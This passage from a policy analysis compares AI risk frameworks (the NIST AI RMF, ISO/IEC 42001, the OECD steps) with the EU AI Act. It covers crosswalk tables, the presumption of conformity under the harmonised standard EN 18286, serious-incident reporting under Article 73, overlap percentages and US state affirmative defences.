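|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build into policies and management | Govern | 5.1 to 5.4 | Clauses 4 to 10 broadly; A.2.2 to A.2.4; A.5.2 |
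| 2. Identify and assess harms | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1 to 5 | 6.3, 6.4 | 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2, 8.4; A.5.2 to A.5.5 |
| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harms | Map 1; Manage 1 to 4 | 6.5 | 6.1.3, 8.3; A.5; A.7 |
| 4. Track results | Measure 1 and 4 | 6.6 | 8.1; clauses 9 and 10; A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8, A.8.4 |
| 5. Communicate | Manage 4 | 6.7 | 7.4; A.6.2.7, A.8.2, A.8.4, A.8.5 |
| 6. Provide remedies | None | None | None |

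Step 5 lists control A.8.4, on communicating incidents, beside Manage 4, the category that contains MANAGE 4.3. This supports the view that Microsoft should have included the corresponding guidance in that row.

The blanks at step 6 show a gap that would not appear in a table built from the AI RMF. The OECD expects a company that has caused harm to help restore the affected person to their earlier position, for example through compensation. The AI RMF covers appeals in MEASURE 3.3 and MANAGE 4.1, but none of its subcategories describes compensation.

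Other omissions are less informative. MEASURE 2, the largest category with 13 subcategories, appears at none of the six steps, although one of the OECD's practical suggestions under step 4, to document test sets, metrics and testing tools, closely follows the wording of MEASURE 2.1. Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 23894 is also missing, even though throughout its guidance the OECD recommends consulting affected people. Consultation may be hard to place in a table of steps because it belongs to all of them.

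### Use in planning and agreement between mappers

The case for these tables is that they help people plan. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system already has training records, a risk register and supplier files. Its staff can use a crosswalk to see which of these to open first when they take up the AI RMF. If a match is loose, they lose only some reading time, provided they check both texts. West, Hubbard and Friedman, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a think tank, compared several frameworks and concluded that they complement each other. On that view, a company would use the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 together.

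Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, calls control-level crosswalks "both incomplete and, in places, misleading" because they conceal the documents' differences in subject. Dhiman still recommends one shared library of controls and evidence. Such a library can hold the evidence for both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as long as staff keep the two sets of requirements separate.

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, combined 154 requirements from ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act into 12 controls for AI in transport systems, supported by 20 types of document. In scenarios covering vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services, their software calculated that companies would need 45.9% fewer documents than if they handled each framework separately. The figure depends on the paper's own matches between requirements and its own estimate of the separate workload. The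 researchers caution that it does not show that a company is ready for an audit, and practitioners have not yet tested the method.

Their matching rules are more demanding than those behind the tables on NIST's list. For each pair of requirements they ask three questions:

- Do both call for the same action on the same thing?
- Would one document satisfy an assessor checking either requirement?
- Does every way of meeting one also meet the other?

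The first question would show that Microsoft's entries for MANAGE 2.4 are weak, because writing down a system's intended use is a different action from switching the system off.

Even with written rules, two people may classify the same pair differently. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Butt and colleagues leave a test of agreement between mappers to future work, and none of the crosswalks on NIST's list reports one. Existing tables clearly disagree on at least one subcategory, MAP 5.2. Butt and colleagues treated it as part of risk identification and analysis and matched it with clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft matched it with guidance on design processes, monitoring and external reporting, which is closer to the subcategory's subject of engagement and feedback.

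For now, Butt and colleagues rely on software that checks whether every requirement links to a control, and it found no broken links. However, their catalogue cites ISO/IEC 42001 controls numbered as high as A.18, while the published standard's controls end at A.10.

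## When following a standard counts as complying with the EU AI Act

Whether a company complies with the EU AI Act depends on the Act's own rules, so even a crosswalk with no errors would not settle the question. Many compliance guides nevertheless suggest that a company following both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF already largely complies, because the two cover the Act's subjects. Modulos, which sells governance software, comes close to this argument in *AI governance frameworks compared* (2024), claiming that a well-run ISO/IEC 42001 system "produces most of the evidence the EU AI Act asks for".

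The first premise holds for broad subjects. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF deal with nearly all of these. But a document can cover a subject without including the specific duty the Act imposes. Modulos gives the example of a control for documenting how a company prevents and reduces bias, and claims that this work satisfies all three frameworks. Article 10 of the Act also requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. A company could document its bias checks carefully and still fail to meet this requirement, for example by training a system on Spanish data for use in Finland.

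The second premise, that the company follows both documents, is hard to establish. There is no certificate for the AI RMF, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the scope the company chose, which may exclude the system in question.

The conclusion fails because "largely" complying has no legal standing. Each duty applies separately, so a provider that meets nineteen duties out of twenty is still in breach of the one it misses.

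### Article 40 and the first cited standard

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the law. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI RMF has been through this process, so neither gives a presumption of conformity.

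A presumption of conformity lets a provider rely on the standard to show compliance, and an authority that suspects a breach has to show why the standard was not enough. The European Commission, in a reply published by the EU's Ombudsman, described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". This wording is too strong, because an authority can rebut the presumption.

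Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Its ISO/IEC 42001 records may well help, but it has to show how it meets each duty.

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for providers. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, announced the standard's publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy database, the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

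On 23 July, BSI, the UK's national standards body, described EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). This was almost three months before the presumption took effect, so a company that relied on the published standard in August had no presumption of conformity.

Two annexes to EN 18286 look similar but have different effects. Annex ZA links the standard's clauses to Article 17(1), which lists what a provider's quality management system must include, and to part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. The citation gives a provider that meets those clauses a presumption of conformity with the linked parts of the Act. Annex C is an ordinary crosswalk between the standard's clauses and ISO/IEC 42001. It can help a certified company find records to reuse, but it gives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate no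 legal effect.

The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 11 but not Article 17. The Commission has since cited a standard written mainly for Article 17, so it evidently reads the presumption more widely than the request describes.

A presumption that a provider's quality management system complies does not extend to the product. A provider could follow every clause of EN 18286 and still sell a system that is less accurate than Article 15 requires.

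### Dates and missing standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its recitals cite the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

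The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026. At the time of the update, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the rest were still in development. BSI webinar slides by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (*EN 18286*, 2026) list the main drafts. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

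| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |

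Providers could not claim a presumption of conformity with the requirements on systems themselves, except for the part of Article 11(1) linked to EN 18286. The Commission had not yet even requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It instead pointed their providers to its Code of Practice, which, as European Parliament Research notes, cannot give this presumption.

The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open. Her request has some force because private bodies write the standards, but a cited standard changes what a company must prove to a regulator.

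### Article 17 beside ISO/IEC 42001

Naderi and colleagues also compared the contents of Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001, to explain why Europe needed another management standard.

| What Article 17 requires | What BSI found in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for processes; controls that a company can select |
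| Procedures for managing data | Annex A.7 controls, also selectable |
| Monitoring after a system reaches the market | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and assessment bodies | Nothing |

A second comparison starts from EN 18286 and rates its overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as "high" in leadership, planning, support, documented information, performance evaluation and improvement. It also rates the overlap in management system scope as high, but warns that the two standards define scope differently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets the scope around its organisation, while under EN 18286 it has to name a set of AI systems and keep evidence for each. A firm with three products could use the same staff training programme for all of them but would need separate test results for each.

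The standards also use "quality" differently, according to BSI. In ISO 9000, the vocabulary for ISO's quality standards, it means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286, it means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, so a high-risk product that satisfies its customers may still fall short.

BSI sells training and certification for AI standards, and it labels the overlap ratings its "own assessment". In one slide, it also wrongly claims that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system must undergo a third-party assessment. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, assess their own conformity. The main gaps in BSI's comparison are still credible, because ISO wrote its standard for organisations worldwide and had no reason to include a strategy for an EU conformity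 assessment or a duty to notify EU authorities.

### One duty in practice: reporting a serious incident

Suppose a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank. The company is the provider, and the system is high-risk because Annex III lists credit scoring. On 1 March 2028 the bank discovers that, since a recent update, the system has been giving women lower scores than men with the same finances, and tells the provider that day.

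Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so sex discrimination in lending could qualify. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people across several member states.

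If the provider does not have all the facts by 16 March, it can send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who overwrote the faulty update before then, even with good intentions, could therefore put the company in breach.

ISO/IEC 42001 would have prepared the provider for part of this. Control A.8.4 calls for a plan to communicate incidents to users, in this case the bank. Control A.8.5 calls for the organisation to determine its obligations to report information to interested parties, which can include a regulator. BSI's "nothing" is therefore slightly overstated, since a company that applied A.8.5 properly should find out about Article 73. The deadlines, the authority and the ban on altering the system come from the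 Act.

GOVERN 1.1 of the AI RMF, on understanding legal requirements, would also lead the company to Article 73. MANAGE 4.3, on communicating incidents, has no deadline and doesn't mention regulators, but it does include affected communities, such as the women who received low scores. Article 73 requires a report only to the authority. In NIST's mapping method, MANAGE 4.3 and Article 73 intersect, so a company could satisfy either one and fail the other.

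EN 18286 has a clause on serious-incident reporting because Article 17(1) requires providers to have procedures for it. A provider that meets the clause is presumed to have adequate procedures. Annex ZA does not link the standard to Article 73, which sets the reporting deadlines, so a provider with an excellent procedure still breaches that article if it reports late.

The position is different for a bank that builds the system for its own use, because the bank is then the provider. Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance is deemed to meet most of the duty to have a quality management system. This is another case where the Act itself creates legal conformity. The Act would still require the bank to set up risk management, monitoring after release and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

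### Differences that remain in any table

Dhiman identifies three differences between the Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF that better mapping cannot remove. The most important is legal status. Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the law. That goes a little too far, because a provider can show a regulator its certificate and audit records as evidence that a procedure exists. But the provider cannot offer the certificate in place of proof that a particular system meets the Act.

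ISO/IEC 42001 also covers how a company manages AI overall, while Article 10 of the Act applies to each high-risk system. A company-wide data policy may therefore satisfy an ISO auditor without showing that the data behind one credit-scoring model meets Article 10.

Finally, the Act and the AI RMF define risk differently. The Act categorizes a system mainly by its intended purpose, while a company using the AI RMF assesses risk in context. A credit-scoring system remains high-risk in law even if its measured error rate is very low. The Act makes an exception for some listed systems that perform only minor tasks, but never for systems that profile people, as credit-scoring systems do. Conversely, a chatbot that gives bad advice about debts may fall outside the high-risk list and still do serious harm. Dhiman recommends recording the result under each framework separately, so that a reassuring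 internal assessment does not replace the legal category.

In Dhiman's credit-scoring example of a shared library of evidence, the same model documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs and fundamental-rights impact assessment are used for certification, internal risk management and the Act. Sharing the evidence makes sense because repeating a bias test in three departments does not make it more reliable.

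The example is less clear about who has to do what. It describes a financial institution "deploying" the system, but the provider must prepare the technical documentation, while the deployer must carry out the fundamental-rights impact assessment. If the bank bought the system, it and the provider would need to divide the file between them. Dhiman's table of shared subjects also places Article 73, on reporting incidents to regulators, beside clauses 9 and 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, on performance evaluation and improvement. Neither clause covers such reporting, so a reader could make the kind of mistake the paper warns about.

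The method's savings are plausible but unmeasured, because nobody has yet tested it in the field. Dhiman proposes applying it to a portfolio of real systems and comparing it with separate compliance programmes on the number of duplicated controls and the rate at which staff find gaps.

### Overlap percentages

Vendors and industry groups often express the overlap as a percentage, and their figures vary widely. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives 70–80%. One count by Modulos found nine shared controls at the level of individual systems, or 8% of its controls for the AI Act. In its 2024 comparison, Modulos had reported that ISO/IEC 42001 covers "roughly 50%" of the work for the Act.

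The 50% figure comes from Modulos, which broke the frameworks into small tasks, counted 128 for the Act and found that ISO/IEC 42001 shared 65 of them. The count includes organisation-wide tasks, such as assigning responsibilities, which a management-system standard naturally covers well. A count restricted to individual systems excludes them.

Modulos's figure of about 60% for the controls shared by all three frameworks also depends on the denominator. The 59 shared controls it counted make up 61% of its ISO/IEC 42001 set, 69% of its AI RMF set, 46% of its AI Act set and a little over a third of all distinct controls. The comparison also seems to contain a labelling mistake. Modulos reports 21 controls as unique to the AI RMF, but its totals add up only if ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF share those 21, leaving six unique to the AI RMF.

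Such a percentage depends on how finely the analyst divides the duties. If seven of ten controls match ISO/IEC 42001, the overlap is 70%. Suppose one of the unmatched controls is "report serious incidents". If the analyst splits it into five (identify the authority, meet the deadline, complete the report, investigate, preserve the system), the list grows to fourteen and the overlap drops to 50%, though the company has the same amount of work to do. These percentages may roughly indicate how much material a company can reuse, but they don't measure how close it is to complying.

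### Defences under US state law

Some US states have made the AI RMF or its supplement a basis for an affirmative defence, which is a reason for escaping liability that the defendant has to prove. Colorado's 2024 AI Act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for this defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, Dhiman reports. Under the 2024 law, a company that followed the framework also had to discover and cure its violation to use the defence.

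Texas has a narrower provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised risk management framework for AI. The law doesn't name the AI RMF itself, though it would probably qualify as another recognised framework. The law refers to the "most recent version" of the supplement, so a revision by NIST could change what a company has to follow to keep the defence.
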